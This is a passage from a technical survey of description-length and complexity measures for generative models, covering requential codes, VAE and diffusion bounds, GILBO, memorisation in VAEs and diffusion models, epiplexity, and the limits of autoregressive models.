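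Sending a model this way is another matter. Ordered random coding, a method that Theis and Yosri introduced, searches about 2^KL proposals per message. For the batch of 524,288 tokens above, that would be a number with almost 8,000 digits. Splitting each batch into blocks makes the search shorter but adds overhead to every block. The formulas that Qiu and colleagues give lead to these figures:

| KL divergence per block, bits | Proposals to search | Message length, at most, bits | Encoding, compared with ordinary training |
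|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 32 | 15.4 | 23 times the computation |
| 10 | 1,024 | 22.1 | 685 times |
| 20 | about 1 million | 34.0 | 700,000 times |
| 40 | about 1 trillion | 55.9 | 730 billion times |

With 5-bit blocks the code could be three times as long as the divergence, and encoding would still take as much computation as 23 training runs. Flamich and Gündüz report a proof that any method that picks from a list of random proposals needs a number of proposals that grows at least exponentially with the information sent. Faster methods exist only for distributions with a special structure. Decoding takes about as much computation as ordinary training, whatever the block size.

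### How short the codes are

Qiu and colleagues trained transformers with about 100 million parameters on two billion tokens from each of three datasets: web text split into characters, web text split into ordinary tokens, and small greyscale pictures with one token per pixel. On all three, the requential code used between a tenth and a hundredth as many bits per token as the prequential code.

At four bits per weight, these networks would take up 50 megabytes, which is an optimistic figure for quantisation because it assumes that rounding the weights does no harm. The requential codes were shorter than this on all three datasets, and much shorter for the characters and the pictures. The prequential codes were longer than the 400 megabytes needed to store the weights at 32 bits each, so they were useless as descriptions of the networks. Even after subtracting the bits for the data given the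 final network, the prequential estimates were well above the requential lengths.

Qiu and colleagues report a description length of about one bit per parameter for language models trained on 20 tokens per parameter, a ratio often recommended for the best use of computation. That is a twentieth of a bit per training token.

The subtraction may still be good enough for ranking datasets. Finzi and colleagues compared the two estimates on natural data and several kinds of artificial data, including patterns generated by simple rules. The prequential estimate was typically several times larger, but the two correlated well, especially among datasets of the same kind. They recommend it for rough rankings when someone already has a loss curve from an expensive training run, but warn that the correlation may not hold for other datasets or training settings.

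### Larger models with shorter descriptions

Qiu and colleagues tested how description length changes with size by training networks with 1.7 million to 247 million parameters on the characters and the pictures, and networks with up to a billion parameters on ordinary web text. In each comparison, they measured how many bits the code had used when each larger network reached the smallest network's final loss. The number of bits fell as the networks grew, even though the parameter count rose about a hundredfold. The larger networks needed well under one bit per parameter, which is less than any code that stores every weight can achieve.

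Larger networks learn more from each token, so they reach the target loss after fewer batches and therefore fewer messages. The comparison is therefore between a small network at the end of its training and a large one at an early stage. If each network trains on an amount of data proportional to its size, the larger one ends up with a lower loss and a longer description, although the description grows more slowly than the parameter count. The result concerns networks with equal loss and does not imply that large models are simpler in general.

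Groups of networks gave a similar result. Qiu and colleagues trained one, two, four or eight networks of 77 million parameters each and averaged their predictions. The networks in a group started from different random weights but trained on the same accepted batches, so one series of messages was enough to rebuild the whole group. The group of eight had over 600 million parameters, yet it needed fewer bits than a single network to reach the single network's final loss. Qiu and colleagues attribute this to averaging, which cancels some of the random variation between the networks and so keeps the group closer to the teacher.

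Part of the advantage comes from extra computation, as Qiu and colleagues acknowledge. The receiver has to train the larger network, or all eight members, to decode the message. A small network might have an equally short description if its code could use as much computation, for example by having a larger model generate the small one's training data. The larger networks have the shortest descriptions found so far, but the experiments don't prove that small networks with the same loss are more complex.

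### Random strings, images and text

Because the requential length doesn't depend on the parameter count or the entropy of the data, it can measure how much a given network learns from different datasets. Qiu and colleagues measured this for the four models with similar quantised sizes, which were trained on random strings, repeating strings, images and text. Each model trained for only one pass over its data so that it would not memorise random details.

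Text gave the longest code, followed by images, while random and repeating strings gave very short ones. Random strings contain nothing for the teacher to learn, so its predictions stay close to the student's and there is almost no divergence to encode. On repeating strings, both networks soon learn the pattern, and their predictions then match. The prequential code gave similar lengths for random strings, images and text, because it has to record the random content of all three.

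The image data had higher entropy than the text, but the network learned less from it. This may be specific to the format, since the images were 32 by 32 pixels, in greyscale, and the network read them as a single line of pixels. The ranking could differ for large colour photographs or a network designed for images.

### What the length leaves out

A requential code describes the student, so measuring a model trained in the ordinary way requires using it as the teacher and training a student to imitate it. The student will differ somewhat from the original model, so the code length is only meaningful alongside the student's loss. Quantisation has the same limitation in principle, because it also describes an altered network. However, requential coding needs a new training run for every model, whereas anyone with the weights can quantise them.

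The code length also depends on how well the sender schedules the teacher. Qiu and colleagues used simple schedules and expect better ones to give much shorter codes, so their figures are upper limits. A schedule that suits one model better than another could by itself change which looks simpler.

The code also includes information that the student has since forgotten. If a network learns French and then trains on English until its French is gone, the messages that taught it French remain in the code, because the receiver has to repeat all of the training. Every batch adds bits, and none are removed. This growth lets Qiu and colleagues predict overfitting when training goes over the same data repeatedly. They leave open whether a code could omit forgotten information, so the requential length may be far above the true description length for a model that has gone through several rounds of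 training on different data.

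## Generative models without an exact likelihood

Autoregressive models and normalising flows give the exact probability needed to calculate a code length. VAEs and diffusion models give only a lower bound on that probability, and therefore an upper bound on the code length. GANs give neither the probability nor a bound on it.

### The VAE objective as a code length

A VAE draws hidden variables z from a fixed distribution p(z), usually a standard bell curve, and one of its networks, the decoder, turns them into a distribution p(x | z) over images x. The probability of x is the average of p(x | z) over every possible z. The other network, the encoder, gives a distribution q(z | x) over the values of z that probably lie behind x. Van den Burg and Williams (2021), in *On Memorization in Probabilistic Deep Generative Models*, give the bound that training maximises. With the sign reversed and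 the logarithms in base 2, it is

code length of x ≤ KL(q(z | x) ‖ p(z)) + the average of −log₂ p(x | z) over z drawn from q(z | x).

Both terms on the right are message lengths. The sender first encodes z, then encodes the image using the decoder's distribution for that z. With bits-back coding, which recovers the random bits used to choose z, encoding z takes a net KL(q ‖ p) bits. Training a VAE therefore directly shortens the message. Hinton and van Camp's variational code has the same form, with network weights in place of hidden variables.

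Suppose z has four equally likely values. Two of them each give a certain image a probability of 1/8, and the other two never produce it. The image then has a probability of 1/16 and a code length of 4 bits. If the encoder chooses between the two good values at random, stating z takes 1 bit and encoding the image takes 3, so the total matches the exact code length of 4 bits. If the encoder always chooses the same good value, stating z takes 2 bits and the total is 5 bits.

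The extra bit is the KL divergence between the encoder's distribution and the exact distribution of z given the image. A poor approximation to the posterior lengthens the variational code for weights in the same way. Van den Burg and Williams get closer to the model's exact probability for the image by drawing many values of z from the encoder and averaging the decoder's probabilities for the image, with weights that correct for drawing z from the encoder instead of the prior.

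The VAE objective measures only the description length of the data given the model. The sender and receiver must already share the decoder, and also the encoder, which the receiver needs to recover the bits returned by bits-back coding. The total description length also includes the weights of both networks.

### Diffusion models and GANs

A diffusion model applies the same idea with many layers of hidden variables, each a noisier copy of the image than the last. Its encoder only adds noise, so it needs no training. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (Lai, Song and colleagues, 2025) traces this view of diffusion back to VAEs.

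Sule, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Loss Curvature as a Sampling-Free Proxy for Memorization in Diffusion Models*, quote a theorem that gives the slack in the bound exactly:

code length = denoising loss + a constant − gap.

The constant depends on the size of the images and the noise schedule. The gap is never negative. A diffusion model learns, for each noise level, the direction in which probability rises fastest, and the gap measures how far these learned directions are from the correct ones for the distribution that the model actually generates. (Sule and colleagues print the gap with a plus sign, but then the loss would be a lower bound on the code length.)

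The theorem requires the loss to weight the noise levels in a particular way. Developers who use another weighting, perhaps because it gives better images, have to recompute the loss with the required weighting before they can treat it as a bound on code length.

The bound can also rank two models wrongly. Suppose one model has a bound of 3.00 bits per pixel and a gap of 0.02, and another has a bound of 3.01 and a gap of 0.05. The second has the shorter code, 2.96 bits against 2.98, although its bound is higher.

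Code lengths are even harder to compute for GANs. A typical generator turns 64 random numbers into an image, so for MNIST digits, which have 784 pixels, its possible outputs form a surface of at most 64 dimensions in a 784-dimensional space. A real digit almost never lies exactly on that surface, so the generator gives it a probability of zero and the code length is infinite. Adding noise to the outputs makes the code length finite, but the result then depends on the amount of noise. *GILBO* (Alemi and Fischer, 2018) describes such estimates as "very expensive" for GANs and proposes measuring a different quantity.

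### GILBO: the information between a sample and its hidden input

GILBO, short for Generative Information Lower Bound, estimates how much one learns about a generator's hidden input by seeing its output. Anyone with a trained generator can compute it as follows:

1. Draw hidden inputs z from p(z) and run the generator on them, which gives as many pairs of z and x as needed.
2. Train a new encoder e(z | x) to guess the hidden input from the output.
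3. Generate new pairs and average log(e(z | x) / p(z)) over them.

The average is a lower bound on the mutual information between input and output. The bound holds for any encoder, though a poor one makes it looser. The calculation uses no real data and works for both VAEs and GANs.

A generator that ignores its input scores zero. A generator that produces one image for positive inputs and another for negative inputs, each half the time, scores 1 bit. One that returns each of 50,000 training images equally often scores log₂ 50,000, or 15.6 bits. Alemi and Fischer report results in nats (1 nat is 1.44 bits), which makes the last score 10.8 nats.

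On each of four datasets, Alemi and Fischer computed GILBO for 700 GANs, trained with seven objectives, and 100 VAEs. They compared it with the Fréchet Inception distance (FID), a common score that compares the mean and spread of image features in generated and real images, where lower is better. On MNIST, the models with the best FID all had a GILBO of about 11 nats, close to the logarithm of the number of training images, and FID got worse as GILBO moved away from 11 in either direction. The best models on FashionMNIST, a set of clothing images, also had a GILBO close to the logarithm of the number of training images. They call the MNIST cluster suspicious, because a generator that had memorised the training set would have about the same GILBO.

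On CIFAR-10 and the CelebA face photographs, GANs with similar FID had very different GILBOs. Three GANs trained on CelebA all had an FID of 49:

| Model | GILBO, nats | Tighter estimate, nats |
|---|---|---|
| First | 41 | 87 |
| Second | 70 | 111 |
| Third | 104 | 155 |

Alemi and Fischer obtained the tighter estimate by searching separately for the hidden input behind each image, which takes far more computation. The order of the three models stayed the same, and 128 repeated measurements of each model's GILBO differed by less than 2%. Comparisons between models therefore seem reliable if the models all use the same kind of encoder. The absolute values are not reliable, since the first model's value more than doubled with the tighter estimate.

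This weakens the case for memorisation on MNIST. If the bound is as loose there as it was on CelebA, the true figure could be 22 nats, enough for 3.6 billion different digit images, and the match with the size of the training set would be a coincidence.

GILBO is also a poor guide to a generator's description length, although Alemi and Fischer describe it as a measure of the model's complexity. It measures how many distinguishable outputs the generator can produce. A generator that returns one of 1,024 memorised photographs has a mutual information of only 10 bits, but storing the photographs takes megabytes. A generator that draws a dot at one of a million positions has a mutual information of almost 20 bits, but its code is only a few lines long.

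### Scores that a few copied images can fool

Thanh-Tung and Tran (2020), in *Toward a Generalization Metric for Deep Generative Models*, count a model as generalising if it can produce more different data points from the source than a model that has memorised the training set. They then asked how small a part of the training set a generator could copy and still score as well as one that reproduces all of it. For the common scores the answer was very small:

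- The Inception Score uses a classifier and favours images that it recognises confidently and that cover all classes evenly. One image per class is enough.
- One version of precision and recall sorts real and generated images into clusters and compares how many fall in each. One image per cluster is enough, if the generator repeats each of them the right number of times.
- Another version draws a sphere around each image, reaching to its nearest neighbours, and checks which images fall inside the spheres. The two training images furthest apart are enough.
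- The neural net divergence trains a network to tell generated images from real ones, and is low if the network finds this hard. Copies of 1,000 MNIST digits with fresh noise added scored much better than all 60,000 clean digits.

Fresh noise makes each copy look like a new image. Thanh-Tung and Tran fixed this by generating 60,000 images once and training the network only on those. With this change, more noise made the score worse, as it should.

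### A metric that adds complexity to fit

Their own metric borrows from MDL the sum of a code length and a parametric complexity. GANs have no code length, so Thanh-Tung and Tran use a divergence between the training images and the generated ones instead. In place of parametric complexity, they measure how abruptly the output changes as the hidden input moves. The total is

α × divergence + the average maximum speed,

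where α is a weight that the user chooses. To compute the second term, one picks two hidden inputs at random, moves from one to the other at a constant rate, and records the highest speed at which the output changes on the way. The average covers many such pairs.

Suppose the real data are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the hidden input also runs from 0 to 1. One generator returns its input unchanged. Another has memorised the two training points, 0 and 1, and switches from one to the other as its input goes from 0.475 to 0.525, which is 5% of the input range.

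| Generator | Path length, end to end | Maximum speed, end to end | Maximum speed, average over random pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spreads the change evenly | 1 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Jumps between two memorised points | 1 | 20 | 5.2 |

Both generators cover the same distance from end to end, so path length doesn't distinguish them. Maximum speed does, because the memoriser has to cover that distance in a twentieth of the time.

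Thanh-Tung and Tran tested this on five GAN variants trained on MNIST. The variants differ mainly in how they penalise the gradients of the discriminator, the network that scores the images. Two used the zero-gradient penalty, which pushes those gradients towards zero. One used the one-gradient penalty, which pushes their size towards 1, and one used the R1 penalty, which applies only to real images. The fifth combined the one-gradient penalty with a new term that makes the generator's speed as even as possible.

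Variants with clearly different maximum speeds had nearly the same average path length. The complexity term was lower with the zero-gradient penalty than with the one-gradient or R1 penalties, and it rose during training. The fifth variant's complexity was by far the lowest and did not rise during training.

This last result is partly circular, since training made that generator's speed even and the metric gives better scores for even speed. The corrected neural net divergence is a better check, and by it the fifth variant did about as well as the best of the others. But the two measures don't always agree. Of two variants without the new term, the one with the lower divergence had images that changed just as abruptly as the other's.

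There are several reasons to be cautious about the metric as a form of MDL:

- Speed is not in bits. If pixel values run from 0 to 255 instead of from 0 to 1, every speed is 255 times higher, and the balance with the divergence changes.
- The metric has no rule for choosing α. Thanh-Tung and Tran say that they have not tested its effect in practice, and their experiments show the divergence and the complexity separately instead of the sum.
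- Parametric complexity belongs to a family of models, while the speed belongs to one trained generator. The argument that links them is only that a family allowed to change faster contains more different functions.
- The metric assumes that a path through plausible data connects any two data points. If the real data form separate clusters, a good generator has to jump between them, and the metric penalises it for this.

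The experimental part of the paper calls the speed term "computational complexity", but the term measures smoothness, not computation time or description length. The generator that returns one of two images according to the sign of its input can be described in a single instruction, yet its speed at zero is infinite.

The term is still a useful warning sign of memorisation in GANs with similar designs, but neither it nor the full metric can substitute for a description length.

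### Memorisation scores for VAEs

Where a model gives at least an approximate probability, one can measure memorisation in bits for each training example. Van den Burg and Williams define the memorisation score of an example as

log P(x | model trained on all the data) − log P(x | model trained on everything except x).

An example's score is the number of bits, or nats, by which its code gets shorter because the model trained on it. A score of 10 nats means that training on the example made it about 22,000 times more probable. Retraining the model once for each example would take too long, so the data is split into ten parts and a model is trained with each part left out in turn. This is repeated ten times, so each set-up requires 100 trained models.

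On CIFAR-10, a VAE's memorisation scores ranged from about −180 to 900 nats, with a median of 97. Some of the highest-scoring photographs looked odd, but others looked ordinary. On CelebA, more than half of the most memorised 5% of images were about as probable as typical images after the model had trained on them, so looking only for images with unusual probabilities would miss many memorised images.

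The score also detects memorisation that the generalisation gap does not show. A VAE trained on MNIST at a low learning rate had no visible gap between training and test loss. But including one particular digit in the training set shortened that digit's code from about 257 bits to 140, roughly the average for digits of its kind. The gap is approximately the average of all the scores, so a single score of 80 nats among 60,000 digits changes it by about 0.001 nats. At a higher learning rate, high scores appeared before any gap did, so stopping training when the gap opens would be too late to keep the model from memorising some examples.

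Many researchers look for memorisation by comparing generated images with their nearest neighbours in the training set. Van den Burg and Williams found only a weak relation between this test and their score, which measures how much the model depends on a training example rather than how close its samples come to one.

### When diffusion models copy their training data

A diffusion model that fits its training objective perfectly only copies its training set. *On the Edge of Memorization in Diffusion Models* (Buchanan, Pai and colleagues, 2025) studies when a model of limited size starts to copy. The experiments used artificial data from a mixture of K bell-shaped clusters and models that could represent M clusters. A model could use this capacity to represent the K true clusters, or to store M training points as clusters of zero width. Buchanan, Pai and colleagues predicted that it would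 copy when storing points gave the lower training loss. Trained models started to copy when M reached about four fifths of the number of training examples.

A two-part code would penalise copying the training data because it counts the bits needed to describe the model. With 200 examples in 50 dimensions and 12 true clusters, storing 160 points at 16 bits per coordinate takes 128,000 bits, while storing the centres of the true clusters takes 9,600. Training adds no such penalty for what the model stores, so another limit has to prevent copying.

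In practice that limit is often training time. Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize*, trained a network with four million parameters on sets of 128 to 32,768 small grey face photographs. They counted a generated image as a copy if its nearest training image was less than a third as far away as the second nearest. (This test misses copies of a photograph that appears twice in the training set, since the two nearest images are then equally close.)

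The models produced good images after about 100,000 training steps, whatever the size of the training set. They began copying training images only after about 300 steps per image in the set, which is around 300,000 steps for 1,024 images and almost ten million for 32,768. Larger datasets therefore leave a longer period in which a model produces good new images. The delay remained when every step used the whole training set, so it was not just because the model saw each image less often. Beyond a certain amount of data, which depends on the model, the network can no longer store the images and doesn't copy them however long it trains.

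*The Physics of Data and Tasks* finds that diffusion models for both images and text also generalise first and copy training data later. Marion and Wu (2026), in *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization*, confirmed on CIFAR-10 that the time before copying grows in proportion to the size of the dataset. They consider it mostly settled that large diffusion models rarely copy because their training stops long before copying would begin.

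Model size has a less simple effect. Marion and Wu's larger models, with up to 201 million parameters, began copying sooner but produced better images before that point. In *Probing Cosmology with Diffusion Models (2026)*, 34% of a smaller network's samples were new when it was trained on 512 astronomical maps, and 100% were new when it was trained on 1,024. For a larger network, the share rose from 17% to 84%. The amount of training was fixed, so the networks went through the smaller set more often, which accounts for part of the difference between the two set sizes.

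The loss on new data is an unreliable sign of whether a model has started copying its training data. Bonnaire and colleagues measured it at a single low noise level, where it rose some time before copies appeared. Sule and colleagues trained models on 128 to 4,096 ImageNet photographs, and the loss on held-out photographs kept falling even though nearly all the models eventually produced only copies. The noise levels may explain part of this disagreement. Kaiser and Kollmann (2026), in *Beyond Sample Copying*, found that overfitting is concentrated at intermediate levels, so an average over all levels can hide it.

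A model's code length for new data can improve while its samples move closer to the training data. In *Biased Generalization in Diffusion Models*, Garnier-Brun, Biggio and colleagues (2026) trained the same network on two separate datasets and found a stage at which the test loss was still falling but samples were already unusually close to the training data. Stopping at the lowest test loss may therefore not be enough where privacy matters. Scores such as FID don't detect the problem either. Marion and Wu got almost the same values whether they compared samples with training images or test images, even as the model went from generating new images to copying training images.

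Sule and colleagues propose a warning sign of copying that doesn't require generating samples. They measure the curvature of the loss, or how sharply it bends when an image changes slightly, and average it separately over training and held-out images. On CelebA the two averages stayed close until copying accelerated, then moved apart. But the curvature at an individual image did not predict how often the model copied it.

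## Measures that count computing time

A description length counts the bits in a message but not the time the receiver needs to decode it. In one comparison, large networks got shorter requential codes than small ones partly because their codes took more computation to decode.

A pseudorandom generator is a fast program that expands a short random string, the seed, into a much longer one that no fast test can distinguish from coin tosses. A string can therefore look random even when a short program prints it quickly. Suppose a generator with 1,000 bytes of code turns a 128-bit seed into a file of one megabyte, or eight million bits. The code and seed together are 8,128 bits long and print the whole file in a fraction of a second, so the file's Kolmogorov complexity is at most about a thousandth of its length.

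Someone who has only the file can't use that short description, because finding the seed could mean trying all 2^128 of them. A machine that tested a billion billion seeds a second would need about ten trillion years. The best that any feasible model can do is give each next bit a probability of one half, so its code length for a new file is eight million bits. (All this assumes that secure generators exist. Nobody has proved it, although modern encryption depends on it.)

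### Levin's measure and logical depth

The simplest fix is to limit the program's running time. The time-bounded Kolmogorov complexity of a string is the length of the shortest program that prints it within a fixed number of steps. This is computable in principle, because one can try programs in order of length, running each for that many steps, until one prints the string. In practice there are far too many programs to try.

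Leonid Levin's measure replaces the deadline with a price. It is the smallest value, over all programs that print the string, of

program length + log₂(running time),

so doubling the running time costs as much as adding one bit to the program. Charles Bennett's logical depth, from 1988, measures time alone. It is the number of steps that a string's nearly shortest programs need, where "nearly" allows a stated number of extra bits. Without that allowance, a program that was one bit shorter and a million times slower could decide the result.

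Suppose that only three programs print a certain string of a million bits:

| Program | Length, bits | Steps | Levin's sum, bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works out the string from scratch | 1,000 | 2^60 | 1,060 |
| Does the same with 30 bits of stored hints | 1,030 | 2^25 | 1,055 |
| Contains a copy of the string | 1,000,000 | 2^20 | 1,000,020 |

The shortest program is 1,000 bits long, which is the Kolmogorov complexity, and takes 2^60 steps, or over 36 years at a billion steps a second. The program with the hints is 1,030 bits long and takes 2^25 steps, or 0.03 seconds. A deadline of 2^40 steps rules out the shortest program, so the complexity rises to 1,030 bits. A deadline of 2^22 steps rules out both, and the complexity is a million bits. Levin's measure, which adds the base-2 logarithm of the running time to the program's length, is 1,055 bits. The logical depth is 2^60 steps with an allowance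 of 10 extra bits, which is too few for the hints, and 2^25 steps with an allowance of 50.

Levin's measure gives very little weight to running time. The 35 extra bits in the table represent a factor of 34 billion in running time. A training run of 10^25 operations would add 83 bits to a network's description, which may be megabytes long, so for neural networks Levin's measure is in effect the same as description length.

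All of these measures also treat the pseudorandom megabyte as simple. Finzi and colleagues point out that the generator runs fast, so the time-bounded complexity stays close to the length of the seed plus the code. If printing the file takes 2^25 steps, Levin's measure is 8,153 bits. The logical depth is small too, as it is for real coin tosses, whose shortest program is little more than a copy of the tosses. The short program that prints the file already contains the seed, so none of these measures counts the work of finding it.

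### Epiplexity

To count that work, Finzi and colleagues proposed epiplexity in January 2026. It measures how much structure an observer with limited computation can extract from a source of data. The candidate models are programs that can both draw a sample and compute the probability of any given outcome within T steps. Among them, take the program P* with the smallest value of

|P| + the average of −log₂ P(X),

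where |P| is the program's length in bits and X is a whole dataset drawn from the source. The length of P* is the epiplexity of the source, and the average code length under P* is its time-bounded entropy.

For coin tosses, the best program is a tiny one that gives every string the same probability, so the epiplexity is close to zero and the entropy is one bit per toss. For a source that prints either 010101… or 101010…, both epiplexity and entropy are close to zero. For the pseudorandom generator with a fresh seed each time, Finzi and colleagues prove that the results are almost the same as for coin tosses, although the source's ordinary entropy is only 128 bits. This depends on the fresh seed, because if the source always printed the same file, the best program could store the seed and the data would no longer look random.

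High epiplexity is harder to establish. Assuming that secure encryption is possible, Finzi and colleagues prove that some sources have an epiplexity that grows, but only in proportion to the logarithm of the data's length. Larger epiplexities have been estimated but not proved.

Epiplexity favours data whose best model is long, since a long best model means there was a lot to learn from the data. This is compatible with MDL because epiplexity compares datasets under a fixed computing budget, while MDL compares models of the same dataset.

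### Estimating it

Nobody can search every program, so Finzi and colleagues search among neural networks:

1. Choose a network size and an amount of training data that fit the budget. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, and scoring the dataset afterwards takes about two.
2. Train the network and estimate its description length, either from the area of the loss curve above the final loss or with the requential code.
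3. Add the code length of the dataset under the trained network, estimated from its loss on held-out data.
4. Repeat with other sizes, amounts of data and settings, and keep the shortest total. Its two parts are the estimates of epiplexity and time-bounded entropy.

A network with 160 million parameters that trains on five billion tokens and then scores one billion uses about 5.1 × 10^18 operations. The estimates depend on the kind of network, because structure that a transformer can't learn counts as randomness.

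With a budget of 6 × 10^18 operations, web text had a higher epiplexity than chess games, and chess games had a higher epiplexity than small photographs. The order of text and images matches the requential results. Epiplexity was a tiny fraction of the total information in every case, and over 99% of the information in the photographs was random detail.

Finzi and colleagues also derive a formula for how the estimate grows when computation is plentiful. If the loss approaches its floor as (D₀/D)^β, where D is the number of training tokens and D₀ and β are constants of the dataset, the epiplexity of a dataset of D tokens is

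β/(1 − β) × D₀^β × D^(1−β).

When β is one half, quadrupling the data only doubles the epiplexity, because later data mostly repeat patterns already present in the earlier data.

### Simple rules with a lot to learn from

An elementary cellular automaton is a row of cells, each 0 or 1, that changes in steps. A cell's next state depends only on its own state and those of its two neighbours. There are 256 possible rules, so naming one takes 8 bits. Finzi and colleagues trained transformers to read a random row of 64 cells and predict the row 48 steps later, with these results:

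| Rule | What the rows look like | Time-bounded entropy | Epiplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | A repeating pattern | Low | Low |
| 30 | Noise | High | Low |
| 54 | Patterns that move and collide | Medium | High |

The programs that generate these three datasets differ in length by at most 8 bits, so program length can't account for the difference.

In another experiment with rule 54, they compared a network that predicted the final row directly with one that worked through the intermediate rows. With a small computing budget, the direct network gave the shorter total description. The description of the network itself grew with the budget, probably because it was learning more of the moving patterns and how they collide. Beyond a certain budget, the step-by-step network became the better model and the epiplexity fell sharply. That network had probably learned the rule itself, which is short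 but takes longer to apply.

An epiplexity value therefore means little unless its computing budget is also given. More computation can make the best model simpler, but Finzi and colleagues expect it to make the best model of natural data more complex at any realistic budget, because the short, slow program (such as a simulation of physics) would take far too long to run.

### The order of the data and transfer to new tasks

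The order of the data matters for chess games, as it does for English text. Finzi and colleagues trained transformers on games written with either the moves or the final position first. The position follows mechanically from the moves, but inferring the moves from the position is hard. Given enough computation, the position-first data had higher time-bounded entropy and higher epiplexity. At small computation budgets, there was no difference.

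They then fine-tuned both models on new tasks. The models were equally accurate at chess puzzles, but the one trained with the position first was significantly better at judging which side was ahead and by how much. This is modest evidence, since there were only two tasks and the models tied on one. The notation may also explain part of the advantage. The evaluation task gives the position in the same notation as the training games, and only the position-first model had been trained to read that notation, while the other had been trained only to write it.

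Finzi and colleagues reanalysed a 2025 experiment in which Jiang and colleagues trained language models with 1.3 billion parameters on 125 billion tokens. Jiang and colleagues' method gave more weight to the kinds of text on which the loss was falling fastest, and it produced higher epiplexity and better results on downstream tasks than ordinary sampling did. The downstream results are more informative than the higher epiplexity, which was expected because favouring text with falling loss comes close to maximising the loss-curve estimate.

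*Epiplexity Guided Data Selection and Generation for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2026) reports a more direct test, in which separate models with 124 million parameters were each trained on 15 billion tokens of scientific papers, computer code, web pages, medical literature or Wikipedia. Across these five kinds of text, epiplexity had a correlation of 0.88 with average accuracy on seven other tasks, while the size of the trained weights had a correlation of 0.01. With only five points, however, the true correlation for epiplexity could be anywhere from about zero to 0.99 by the usual calculation. The kinds of text also differ in how closely they resemble the test questions, and the experiment can't separate the effect of this resemblance from that of epiplexity.

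Finzi and colleagues stress that epiplexity measures information and doesn't guarantee good performance on any particular new task. For instance, a model can extract a great deal of structure from chess games without getting better at French. Epiplexity is also awkward to optimise directly because, as *Compositional Objectives* (2026) notes, neither way of estimating it provides a low-compute signal for each batch of training data.

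### Distributions that autoregressive models cannot represent

Kinds of generative model also differ once computing time is counted. People want a model of text to have parameters that stay compact as the texts get longer, and to score and sample quickly. Autoregressive models can do all three, but in *Limitations of Autoregressive Models and Their Alternatives*, Lin, Jaech and colleagues (2021) prove that autoregressive models with these properties cannot represent some distributions.

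Their example is a set of strings that each consist of a logical formula followed by values that make it true, with 1 for true and 0 for false. Scoring a string is easy, because it only requires putting the values into the formula. If the formula comes out true, the string gets a probability that depends only on its length, and otherwise it gets zero. An autoregressive model has a much harder task, because right after the formula it needs the probability that the first value is a 1, and that depends on how many of the possible endings are valid.

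Computing next-symbol probabilities for these strings would be enough to determine whether any given formula has a solution. Any formula F can be extended to a new one, "A is false, or F is true", whose endings give the value of the new variable A first. If F has three variables and two of their eight combinations make it true, the new formula has ten valid endings, eight with A false and two with A true, so a 1, meaning A is true, has probability 0.2. If no combination makes F true, the probability is zero. Deciding whether a formula has a solution is the satisfiability problem, and every known method for it takes exponentially long in the worst case.

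The proof rests on the widely believed assumption that satisfiability is hard to solve even with a precomputed table of reasonable size. A model's parameters are such a table, so the result holds however much data and computation went into training. A model could escape this limit only if its parameters or running time grew faster than any power of the string's length.

Lin and colleagues prove that, for some distributions of this kind, no compact autoregressive model can approximate the next-symbol probabilities even to within a constant factor. For some distributions, any such model that gives every valid string nonzero probability will rank some invalid string at least as high as a valid one.

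These theorems concern worst cases as strings grow without limit. They don't give the length at which a particular model fails, and Lin and colleagues leave open whether such models fail on most sets of easily checked strings or only a few.

Cao and Vempala (2025), in *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction*, give an example closer to ordinary text, a sentence that states a large number and then its prime factors. Such sentences are easy to write by picking the primes first and multiplying them, but completing one from the number requires factoring it. If the number has 2,048 bits and two equally long prime factors, the factors add no information to it. A model that can't factor would still need about 1,000 extra bits to encode them.

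### A compressor that no predictor can match

Pseudorandom files give a more extreme case if each one ends with its own 128-bit seed. A compressor can read to the end and send only the seed, and the receiver can run the generator to reproduce the file. An autoregressive model reaches the seed only after encoding the whole megabyte, which takes eight million bits.

Mazor, Morgan and Pass (2026) prove in *Language Modeling is Monotone Compression* that, for some sources, a fast compressor reaches the entropy exactly, while the excess loss of every fast autoregressive model grows at least in proportion to the length of the output. The proof assumes that there are functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse.

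They also show that the compressors that correspond to autoregressive models are the ones that preserve order, meaning that if texts are in alphabetical order, their compressed versions are too. Arithmetic coding has this property, but compressing a file by sending the seed from its end does not. Any fast autoregressive model yields an order-preserving compressor that is at most two bits per text worse, and any fast order-preserving compressor yields an autoregressive model that is at least as good. A good compressor that doesn't preserve order need not yield a good language model.

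A related limit applies to sampling, even for models that never have to compute a probability. A program that keeps a 128-bit seed in private memory can easily write out the pseudorandom file a piece at a time, but one that can only reread its own output seems to need to search through all the seeds. In *Limitations on Autoregressive Token Generation via Sequential Sampling*, Arnon, Bogdanov and colleagues (2026) prove that k bits of private memory can always be removed, but their method makes the program about 2^k times larger.

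The order in which a model writes tokens also affects which distributions it can sample. Arnon and colleagues show that a model that can insert tokens anywhere can write the prime factors first and then insert their product before them. Such a model, without any private memory, can therefore sample some distributions that no fast left-to-right model can.

### What the alternatives cost

Lin and colleagues compare four families, each of which gives up something different:

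| Family | Compact parameters | Fast scoring | Fast sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoregressive | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Energy-based | Yes | Yes, up to an unknown constant | No |
| Autoregressive with latent variables | Yes | No | Yes |
| Lookup table | No | Yes | Yes |

An energy-based model gives each whole string a score, and the string's probability is its score divided by the sum of the scores of all strings. It can represent the formula example directly, since computing the score only requires checking the values. But the sum is infeasible to compute in general, so the model can rank strings but can't give their code lengths, and drawing a sample may take a long search.

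In pilot experiments, Lin and colleagues found that energy-based models did worse on held-out text than comparable autoregressive models. A hybrid that multiplies an autoregressive model's probability by a learned correction did slightly but consistently better than the autoregressive model alone on three collections of text.

A model with latent variables can handle the example in the opposite order, by picking the values first, writing a formula that they satisfy, and keeping the original choice hidden. Sampling is fast, but the probability of a string is a sum over every hidden string that could have led to it. The hidden part has to come first, because hiding symbols at the end of a string doesn't let an autoregressive model represent anything new.

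Language models that write out hidden reasoning before they answer belong to this family. *Beyond Autoregression* (2024) notes that autoregressive transformers can express more when given enough intermediate steps. However, the exact code length of the answer is then impractical to compute, because the answer's probability is a sum over all the chains of reasoning that could produce it. One can estimate this probability by sampling many chains and averaging, but each chain requires a separate run of the model.

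A lookup table can represent anything up to a given length, but its description length grows exponentially with that length. Some practical language models work slightly like a lookup table, because they search a stored copy of their training text as they write. A fair description length for these models has to include that copy.

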